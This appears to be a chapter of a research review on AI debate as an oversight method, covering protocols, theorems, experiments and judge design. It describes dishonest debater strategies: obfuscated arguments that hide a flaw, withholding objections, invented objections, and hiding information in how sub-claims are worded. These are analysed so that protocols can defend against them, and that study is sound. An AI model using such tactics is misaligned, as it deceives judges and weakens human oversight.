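Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version, and readers soon found a problem with it. A random guess is right half the time, so a team with a 10% chance of persuading the judge can raise its chance of winning to 50% with a baseless challenge. One reader called this a fatal flaw and said a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success. The reader suggested asking a yes-or-no question and awarding the win if the partners' answers differ, but acknowledged that a team could then ask something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree.

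Barnes and Christiano describe a simpler version in which the absent teammate reads the debate up to the disputed statement and then answers the cross-examination questions. Nobody has to guess, so a losing team has nothing to gamble on. The debaters also have a reason to leave clear notes, since their teammate may have to answer questions on their behalf.

### Repairs made in 2020

By the end of 2020, the debaters were arguing about which answer to a question was better instead of whether a claim was true. The team made this change because some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king.

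They also added a meta-debate question, which asks which answer is better given everything said in the round. Without it, a dishonest debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false, and the honest debater would have no false claim to challenge. Now the honest debater can recurse on the meta-debate question and explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion.

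Probabilities needed a different payoff. Suppose an honest debater gives an event a 98% chance, which is correct, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the more accurate forecast wins each time, the dishonest debater wins in the 98% of cases where the event happens. Barnes and Christiano therefore reward debaters with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by stating its real probability. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater's average advantage is

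0.98 × ln(0.9999/0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.0001/0.02) ≈ −0.09.

It gains about 0.02 when the event happens but loses about 5.3 when it doesn't, so exaggerating costs more than it earns.

Finally, the honest debater may know that two claims, *A* and *B*, can't both be true, but not know which is false. If it gives each a 50% chance, the judge might multiply these and conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. The 2020 rules let the honest debater give *A* a 50% chance, and *B* a 0% chance if *A* is true.

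### Paying for another round

A training format also needs a way to choose where to recurse when nobody knows who is honest. The team considered letting a randomly picked debater choose. But a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it was picked, so the debate might never reach a claim the judge could understand.

Barnes and Christiano prevent this kind of looping with recursion payments. After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score for another round. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses where to recurse. If both will, the software picks one of them at random. An honest debater with a sound argument can bear the loss because it expects to reach a claim that the judge will accept, whereas a debater going in circles keeps losing score without reaching one.

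In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky proposes the same rule as a remedy for withholding arguments. If Bob saves a bad argument for his last turn, Alice can pay to answer it. The invented numbers from the discussion of speaking order show how this could work. Bob wins 60% of the time with an unanswered false objection and 30% if Alice answers it. For a real flaw, the figures are 80% and 70%. Let a win be worth 1:

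| Price of another round | Alice's expected reward when she is right | When she is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not for sale | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the penalty for answering an objection is 0.05, Alice answers both false and real objections. The difference between being right and being wrong is then 0.40, the same as if Bob had raised his objection early. At 0.20, she answers only false objections, because answering a real one improves her chances by only 10 percentage points. At 0.35, she answers neither, so the rule has no effect.

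The designer also has to decide where the payment goes. If Bob receives it, the rewards still add up to the same total, but with a payment of 0.05 he now earns 0.35 by waiting and only 0.30 by objecting early. If nobody receives it, he gains nothing by waiting, but the game is no longer constant-sum.

Elasky suggests payments as a possible mitigation in debates that recurse on one claim at a time, but gives no experimental results. In a free-text debate, Bob could pay for another round and use it to raise a new false objection, so the problem would begin again.

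### The team's evidence

The OpenAI team originally planned to have online workers judge many debates. It would then statistically compare their accuracy with that of judges who had seen nothing and judges who had read one explanation, which might be right or wrong. The team abandoned the plan partly because online workers tended to rush and partly because debates failed even with good judges.

The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate, and for everyone involved to feel that dishonest answers were fundamentally disadvantaged. They ran debates, mostly among themselves and sometimes with one person playing both debaters, looked for a way to cheat, changed the rules to stop it, and tried again. This process was much faster than collecting enough judgements for a statistical comparison.

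It was a sensible way to find loopholes, since one dishonest strategy that wins reliably shows that a format needs work, but it is much weaker evidence that the finished rules help. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and give individual examples, but they didn't run matched debates with and without it, so nobody can separate its effect from those of recursion, shorter arguments or more practised debaters. When Filan (2021) interviewed Barnes about this work, she said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for it. She didn't expect strong assurance that rules which worked for people would be safe for training powerful systems, but she hoped for principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies.

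The team did try to involve outsiders. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges recruited online had five minutes to assess the final round. The team first wanted to find holes in the experiment itself, and planned to follow with a larger test or prizes for dishonest wins.

Low-quality judgements remained a problem, so Barnes and Christiano eventually accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. They wanted judges who could follow an argument but couldn't solve the debate problems themselves. They also added a "question-definer", who clarified the wording of a problem without seeing the debate, so that debaters wouldn't spend turns arguing over what the problem meant.

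Language models could now play the game with real saved copies, but the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Wells and colleagues used plain proposals, critiques and replies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists cross-examination among the debate protocols relevant to its call for research in complexity theory. In its own work on the rules, the OpenAI team found that dishonest debaters could often build an argument so large that neither side could find the flaw, a problem that neither recursion nor cross-examination could solve.

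## Formats meant to defeat arguments too large to check

In a recursive debate, an argument stands unless the opponent can point to a part the judge will reject, so a dishonest debater gains an advantage by making the argument too large to search. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Three later formats try to remove this advantage by changing what each debater has to do.

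### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 small steps, one of which is false. She presents it as ten parts, each part as ten smaller parts, and each of those as ten steps. Bob picks one of the ten in each round, so after three rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

If Bob can't tell where the error is, he has a one in ten chance of picking correctly each time, and a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the false step. Alice therefore wins 99.9% of these debates. She would win every time with a true answer, so honesty raises her win rate by only 0.1 percentage points. With a ten-step argument, Bob would win at least one debate in ten, so Alice has a strong incentive to add steps.

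Alice doesn't need to know where the error is either, so cross-examination doesn't help. An earlier copy of Alice knows no more than she does and has nothing to contradict.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example in which both debaters know that an error exists. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. When Bob picks an interval, she divides it again. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors.

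Here Bob could ask the judge to run the test. In other debates, his confidence that a conclusion is false may rest on experience that he can't break into steps, so he has nothing to show the judge if he can't find the flaw. The judge can't rule against every long argument that Bob calls suspicious, because Bob would call a sound one suspicious too.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. They call this doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation and the judge needs far less. The task is a set of instructions that takes *T* steps to carry out, and some steps ask for a human judgement. In the simplest version with cross-examination:

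1. Alice carries out the instructions and records the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while doing little more work than it takes to carry out the instructions once. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is.

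In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob works through them all himself, compares his results with Alice's and finds the error. He can do this because each step is small enough for him to predict how a person would judge it. Alice can't use a step like "there is no factor between these two enormous numbers". She would have to write out the divisions, and there are far too many.

People don't always agree, so a second version treats human judgement as partly random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and her instructions tell her to leave out studies with clear flaws. For each study, she states the probability that a person would see a clear flaw. Each debater then supplies a random number, and the sum of the two decides whether the study counts as flawed, so neither can rig the result. If Alice says 75% for one study and Bob thinks this is wrong, he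 stops the debate. The judge puts the question to a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

In this version, the honest side wins at least three debates in five, and a designer can raise that rate by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. The theorem also assumes that small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large one. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most *ε*, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *Kε*. With *K* = 5, errors of one percentage point at every step move the final answer by less than five points. In a task of 1,000 steps, *K* could be as high as about 1,000, and the same errors could then decide the outcome. The number of people the judge must ask grows with *K*².

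The main burden falls on Alice. A programmer who submitted a large software change would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in a form an AI can check but far too long to write out in a form people can check. Debaters could use the short form as a guide and expand only the disputed parts, but that is recursion again, and it brings back the hidden errors.

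*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) achieves a similar saving with one debater and no opponent. The method works if errors in a small share of the human judgements would not change the final answer, or if those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgements seem unlikely to follow such a pattern. Tolerance of a few errors is more plausible, and the next two formats also depend on it.

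### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice chooses which to pursue. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
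2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few sub-claims, whose answers determine the answer to the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The software draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
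5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 with it.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities in the comparison.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Her reward in each round is

stake × direction × (result − Bob's earlier estimate),

where the direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Suppose Bob gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, Alice said this was too low, and Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims then imply 80%. Alice earns half of the stake on average. The stakes rise from round to round, so catching Bob late in the debate more than makes up for earlier losses.

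To see what this does to a hidden error, suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten sub-claims, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, and a person settles the matter. Nine times out of ten the sub-claim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average reward is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

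In the older format, Alice would have won 90% of the time with the same argument. If she did know which sub-claim was false, she could gain by picking it and saying that 90% was too high. But the theorem assumes that Bob can consult copies of Alice as he forms his estimates, so he would know too.

The main theorem has two halves. Let *d* be the number of times the debaters can break a claim down, and let *ρ* measure how fragile the argument is, in a sense explained below. An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to

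(share of questions she answers correctly)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is a small error that Bob can reduce with more computation. Every wrong answer therefore lowers the most that Alice can earn against this Bob. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, she earns at least 1/256 by always being right. If she is right 90% of the time, the limit is 0.9/256 plus *η*.

Bob's work is moderate only if there are few sub-claims at each level. The bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims, which grows from 512 with three sub-claims to about a billion with ten. The proof builds Bob's strategy by correcting his estimates whenever Alice could distinguish them from the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure because it requires the true answers, so training would still have to find the strategy that the proof shows to exist.

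### Fragile arguments

The theorem protects against dishonest provers in general, but it helps honest ones only when their arguments are stable. Suppose each answer to a sub-claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion then has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong, however the errors are arranged.

Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. It takes 15 errors among those 60 to overturn the conclusion. If somebody picks 15 of the 60 at random and reverses them, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to be wrong. So *ρ* is 4. Other arguments are much more fragile:

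| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies support the claim, and a majority decides | 15 of the 60 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim, and a majority decides | Any one of the 50 | 50 |
| A proof has 90 steps, all of them necessary | Any one of the 90 | 90 |

Bob can defeat a fragile argument even when it is right. Suppose Alice has a sound proof with 90 steps. Bob says that its conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. Whichever step she picks, his estimate is off by only 1/90. With the 60 studies, Bob would have to claim that at least 15 are wrong to stay consistent, so at least one of his estimates would be off by 25 percentage points or more, and Alice could pick that one.

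Bob replies to the sound proof just as he would to one with a hidden error, so the format can't tell them apart and accepts neither. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents this as erring on the side of safety, and suggests that debaters might have to write their mathematics in Lean, where software can check it, and debate only the less exact claims. That division seems reasonable for science or law, where conclusions often rest on many pieces of evidence. But many practical arguments outside mathematics also need every step to hold, such as an argument that a program never leaks a password. The prover would have to replace such an argument with one that doesn't depend on every step, which may not exist.

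The 2025 preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the mistake, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability that each sub-claim, taken by itself, is wrong.

### Picking a sub-claim at random

Two of those three, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, are also the lead authors of a simpler format for the same kind of argument. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, drop the probability estimates and give Bob a different pair of moves:

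1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must imply what she said about the claim, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is. If *ρ* is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with chances that he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.
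5. After *d* levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if she was right about it, and Bob wins if she wasn't.

Bob sets his chance of picking each sub-claim *i* by giving it a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. Every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is *ρ*. Each of the 60 studies gets a weight of 1/15, because errors in any 15 of them could overturn the majority, so the sum is 4. A study that could overturn the conclusion alone would get a weight of 1, so Bob would pick it more often.

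If Alice is lying and no more than 45 of the 90 studies support the claim, at least 15 of the 60 she listed must be false. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one, even without knowing which they are. Over *d* levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, which is 1 in 64 for three levels with *ρ* = 4. An honest Alice never loses if she has an argument within the limit and can answer every sub-claim in it. A single loss therefore shows that she lied, had no such argument or could not answer a sub-claim. With 300 repetitions, Bob would catch a wrong answer about 99% of the time. A complete search of the three levels would cover almost a million sub-claims if each claim split into 99.

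This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question separately instead of on average, and the honest strategy is best for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable because Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice's habits.

Li and colleagues also prove that no format can do much better if debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for or predicting individual judgements. Under that condition, finding a flaw in a given argument takes at least about *ρ*^*d* judgements, and this format needs only about that many. They call the format instance-optimal because the bound applies to every individual argument, not only the worst ones. A better method would have to use some knowledge of the internal workings of human judgement, and they doubt that anyone could "read the code" in the way that the classic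 proof techniques require.

The new formats can't separate sound arguments from flawed ones when every step is necessary, as in Alice's original argument of 1,000 steps. Because she needs every step, *ρ* is 10 at each of the three levels, and Bob's chance of catching her is still 1 in 1,000. A limit of 4 on *ρ* removes the reward for hiding an error in such a fragile argument, since Alice loses at once, but anyone with a sound argument of the same shape also loses.

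### The first attempt to train the game

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two language models to play prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. Both models started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and had separate weights. Two commercial models took the place of the human at the end of each debate, using a majority vote over several checks.

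Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to these models' verdicts. Every fifth round, the prover also trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers. Training the estimator more often is in line with the theory, which requires the estimator to have adapted to the current prover.

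Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

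Guan and Hou explain this as a mismatch between incentives and learning. A game that rewards honesty once both sides play well may still not give untrained players a reward signal that teaches them to play that way. They think the failures reinforced each other. Incoherent sub-claims made the final verdicts noisy, the noise kept the estimator from learning, and the estimator's failure to learn left the prover with nothing systematic to exploit.

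Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment is too weak to show that. By their own account, the models were small, the debates were shallow and there was no test of obfuscation. Because the prover barely changed, we can't tell what a capable one would learn from the rewards. The result shows that the game is hard to start, since it needs a prover that can already break claims down sensibly. Guan and Hou recommend checking that the final verdicts are reliable, collecting coherent sub-claims and training the estimator alone before the two models play each other.

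### What debaters can learn from verdicts

In theory, what a debate can certify is also separate from what it can teach the debaters. The usual proofs assume that the debaters know how the judge responds to every argument, but during training they have to learn this from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy may exist for every correct answer without the debaters being able to find it.

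They model training as a series of rounds. In each round, a proposer answers a question, and the debaters exchange arguments and then learn the verdict, but never the true answer. They measure performance by how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

One of their examples has a single question with two possible answers, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. The strong argument makes the judge give the right answer whatever the responder says, while the weak one makes the judge follow the responder. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only when it loses. A quarter of the time, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the responder agrees with that answer, the proposer wins, so it never changes and is wrong in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, this leads to at least 250 mistakes on average.

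A responder that always disagreed would have prevented this. But a strong enough proposer beats every responder in every round, so minimising worst-case losses gives the responder no reason to prefer one reply to another. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose minimising regret, which counts only the responder's losses in rounds it could have won. With that objective, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. The choice of objective may matter less in ordinary training, because against a fixed proposer the responder earns more by winning every round it can, which also minimises its regret.

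In another example, all the questions but one have the same answer whichever judge the debaters face, and the first verdict on the remaining question settles its answer. Cooperating debaters, who use the judge as a source of information and don't care who wins, are wrong at most once. Even debaters who minimise worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds.

Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to explore training with cooperating agents, but it isn't clear how a developer would reward cooperation. These debaters want to minimise mistakes, and nobody in the model tells them when they have made one. If the reward depends on the verdict instead, two cooperating debaters could share the reward by agreeing on whatever the judge believes.

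Judge errors are more troubling in practice. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a good learner makes comparatively few mistakes beyond the number of wrong labels. In debate, wrong verdicts can do several times as much damage. For one simple family of judges, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if every verdict is right, however long training lasts. If an average of 100 verdicts in 1,000 are wrong, no strategy can guarantee fewer than 150 mistakes on average. These are worst cases built for questions with two answers, so they don't predict a language model's error rate, but they show that a judge who is right 90% of the time may produce a less accurate debater.

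### What a safety case needs from the format

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched one based on debate in 2025. As Guan and Hou describe it, a developer would fine-tune a pre-trained model with a debate process that meets the theory's requirements. For obfuscated arguments, this means false answers must receive less reward than true ones even when neither debater can find the flaw. Plain recursive debate fails that requirement, as the 99.9% win rate in the first example shows.

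Prover-estimator debate would also give the developer something to measure. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, suppose Alice's average reward after training is 0.0037 and *η* is 0.0001. The theorem then implies that she answers at least

256 × (0.0037 − 0.0001) ≈ 92%

of the questions correctly, and the developer doesn't need an answer key to work this out. But the calculation is valid only if Bob is as good as the theorem requires. Against an estimator like the one that Guan and Hou trained, a dishonest Alice could earn a high reward too. The developer would need separate evidence that nobody could train a much better Bob against the finished Alice.

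A low reward would be harder to interpret, because Alice may be wrong, or she may be right but have only fragile arguments. Either way, the developer would have no reason to trust her answers, which is safe but not very useful.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges many other gaps in the sketch. One is that people may make systematic errors in the final judgements, which the theorem treats as correct. Another is that a prover can word and divide its sub-claims in many ways, and could use that freedom to hide information in them. Alice could do this while answering correctly throughout, so her average reward wouldn't reveal it.

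## What the judge decides, asks and assumes

In the theorems about recursive debate, the judge checks one small claim and is assumed to get it right. In most experiments, judges read a whole debate and say which answer is correct, and some also question the debaters or choose when to stop.

### The question put to the judge

Take the coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount. Alice correctly says that it used to cost £100, and Bob says £96. A designer could ask the judge any of these questions:

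| Question | How Bob can win | What the judge has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is right, £100 or £96? | Make £96 look more likely than £100 | Which answer has the better case |
| Is Alice's answer of £100 right? | Raise enough doubt about £100 | Whether £100 is right |
| Does 20% off £96 leave £80? | Defend this one step | One multiplication |

When the judge compares two answers, Alice can win by attacking Bob's. She shows that his answer of £96 doesn't fit the discount, and her £100 wins because it is the only other answer. This works well if one of the two answers is sure to be right. But if Alice had said £104, the same attack would have won her the debate even though her answer was wrong.

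If the judge decides only whether Alice's answer is right, Alice has to show that it is, and a wrong answer can lose even when Bob has no better one. Elasky and colleagues asked their judges to decide this, as did both teams that trained proposers and critics in 2026. But Bob then has no answer of his own to defend. He can complain that the question doesn't mention sales tax without giving Alice a rival price to attack. This may be one reason trained critics benefited from inventing objections.

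In Barnes and colleagues' format, the judge decides only the last disputed claim. The judge therefore has very little to do, but the verdict on the whole debate is only as good as the debaters' earlier choices about what to concede and challenge.

Asking the judge about the final answer can leave them to solve the problem alone. The two-proposer format that Elasky and his co-authors abandoned in *When does debate help a weak judge?* carried this risk because neither debater gained by attacking the other's answer. In the coat example, the judge would receive two prices, each with its own reasons. A judge who doesn't think to work back from the sale price would get no help choosing between them.

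Even when the debaters engage with each other, the judge can ignore them and work out the answer independently. Julian Michael and colleagues list this as an open problem in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, because an AI judge may already have learned the answer from its training data. Such a judge would look accurate in tests but be of little use on questions it can't answer alone, which are the ones that matter for debate.

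The designer also has to define what counts as correct. Michael and colleagues asked judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so debaters sometimes argued about what the writer had in mind. A real user has no answer key, and the right answer to an ambiguous question may depend on why the user is asking. The team suggests letting debaters ask about the user's purpose before they commit to an answer, but warns that a debater could then talk the judge into a reading of the question that goes against the judge's interests.

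### A judge who takes part

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge took part throughout. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, and says how likely each answer is.
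2. Both debaters write opening speeches without seeing each other's.
3. The judge gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see, and can comment or ask questions.
4. The judge either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters speak one after the other.

Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The judge's score was

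log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who stops at 80% for the right answer scores −0.32 before penalties. Two more rounds cost 0.1, but if they raise the probability to 95%, the score before penalties improves to −0.07, so they are worth the price. Confident mistakes are expensive, since a judge who gives the right answer only 5% scores −4.3. Over many debates, a judge does best by stating real probabilities.

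The team chose a penalty of 0.05 so that a judge would still gain from a round that raised their confidence from 90% to 92%. Without a penalty, debates could continue until the debaters had quoted the whole story, and the experiment wouldn't measure how well a judge with limited time can do. The penalty didn't apply to debaters. Their score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, and a length penalty would have given a losing debater a reason to argue badly and lose sooner.

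In earlier pilots, the judge only watched, and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. These debates often ended too soon because honest debaters overestimated how clear their case was to someone who hadn't read the story. Judges also ended up with basic confusions that nobody knew to address.

Because the judge decides when to stop, debaters also don't know which speech will be the last. This makes it riskier to save a false claim for the end, since the opponent may get to answer it. But it doesn't remove the advantage of the last word, because the same debater spoke second in every later round. Debaters could also see the judge's probabilities and might guess when the judge was about to stop.

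The team ran the same format with people and with GPT-4 as debaters. In consultancy, the consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater:

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

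Human debate was significantly more accurate than human consultancy (*p* = 0.04), and judges needed fewer rounds. But the evidence is not strong. The team added consultancy months after the debates had begun, so the mix of judges differed. After the team adjusted for this, the *p*-value was 0.0487, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The scores are much less impressive than the accuracies. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. The penalties explain part of this, and overconfidence probably explains much of the rest. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

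GPT-4 was a poor debater. About a third of the text it quoted had already appeared in the same debate. It was also a poor liar. Judges were more accurate when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). The lack of a difference between AI debate and AI consultancy is therefore weak evidence about more persuasive models.

Judges often stopped too early, even though the penalty for continuing was only 0.05. In 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. In another 8%, the judge changed their mind and stopped immediately, so nobody could respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round after the first and after any change of mind. They also point out that the penalty didn't account for the time and effort of judging.

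### Whether the judge's questions help

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debates with and without comments from the judge, using questions about stories the judge couldn't read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, and a preference model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. In static debates, a human judge read the finished transcript. In interactive debates, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round but couldn't change the number of rounds. Across 47 questions, 21 judges made 953 judgements.

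Human judges were right about 88% of the time in both static and interactive debates, compared with 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges did worse than people under every format. GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no arguments. When an AI judge asked questions during the debate, accuracy fell.

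Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let a judge direct the debaters to whatever seems most uncertain. A possible explanation is that a judge who hasn't read the story may not know what to ask for. The researchers reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of them, and had left a question from the judge unaddressed in only 5%.

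In preliminary tests with one model, Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect from letting the judge ask questions, so they left questions out. Neither team trained its debaters or let the judge choose when to stop. Over many rounds of training, questions could discourage evasive answers, but they would also show the debaters which arguments persuaded the judge, true or not.

Asking for a probability instead of only a verdict has clearer benefits, because it lets a designer discard debates that leave the judge unsure. When Khan and colleagues kept only the static-debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Such filtering works only if confidence tracks accuracy. Their human judges were somewhat underconfident, while their AI judges were consistently overconfident.

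### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. If a judge finds convincing evidence that one debater has lied, the other must be the honest one, so the liar loses. If both debaters agree on a claim, the honest one believes it, so the judge can treat it as true. The team thought that looking for a lie would be much easier than weighing two complete cases.

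Their rules are not entirely consistent, because they also tell the judge that exactly one debater is honest. Under that stronger assumption, a judge convinced that Alice was honest would have to conclude that Bob was lying, even if he had only made an innocent mistake.

The assumption doesn't have to be true for the rule to work. Suppose a judge follows it, and three kinds of debater have these invented chances of winning:

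| Debater | Against an honest opponent | Against an opponent who tells one lie | Against an opponent who tells many lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Tells one lie | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Tells many lies | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Honesty is the best choice against every opponent, so both debaters are honest at equilibrium and the judge's assumption is correct. Verdicts in debates between two liars don't affect this, as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time.

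During training, though, the debaters may be far from that equilibrium. In the table, a debater gains nothing by cutting its lies from many to one, because a single proven lie is as damaging as several. It gains only if it stops lying entirely. Training usually improves a model through small steps that each have to increase its reward, so it may never find the honest strategy. Barnes and colleagues raised this concern themselves.

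A reader replied that partial honesty might pay after all. If debates often end when somebody exposes a lie, the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first. Suppose the debaters speak simultaneously, and in each round Alice has a 10% chance of being caught in a lie and Bob has a 20% chance. Ignoring rounds in which both are caught, Bob is caught first with probability

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

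If Alice halves her rate of exposed lies, this rises to 83%, so she has an incentive to lie less even if she doesn't stop completely. The reader added that this depends on how strictly judges punish false statements about minor points. A debater who is about to be caught will start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

Under the strict rule, an honest mistake can also lead the judge to the wrong decision. If the proposer in the debate about the star-shaped network had proved that the critic's arithmetic was wrong, a judge following that rule would have accepted a broken program. The rule about agreed claims is risky in self-play, because copies of one model tend to share false beliefs and may both accept a wrong claim without noticing.

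Michael and colleagues dropped the strict rule partly because their debaters sometimes misread the story and judges couldn't always tell whether a debater had lied. (By contrast, a judge can check a length limit by counting.) The team instead asked judges for the probability that each answer was correct, whatever the debaters had done.

Judges usually turned strongly against anyone caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to. This sometimes led them to choose the wrong answer. In 8% of the human debates they got wrong, the debater with the right answer had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. In at least one debate, that debater had lied on purpose, thinking it would help. The team expects a stricter rule to become more useful as debaters improve and make fewer innocent mistakes.

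The judge also needs to know how to interpret a debater's failure to refute an argument. In the 2018 design, if Bob can't refute Alice's argument, the judge can take that as evidence that she is right. This allows debate to settle questions that the judge couldn't check directly, but it assumes that Bob is skilled enough to find any flaw. Michael and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach, where the judge decides a debate only when one side has given positive proof. Fewer debates would then reach a verdict, and the judge could start to treat a failure to refute as evidence once the debaters had improved.

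### How able the judge has to be

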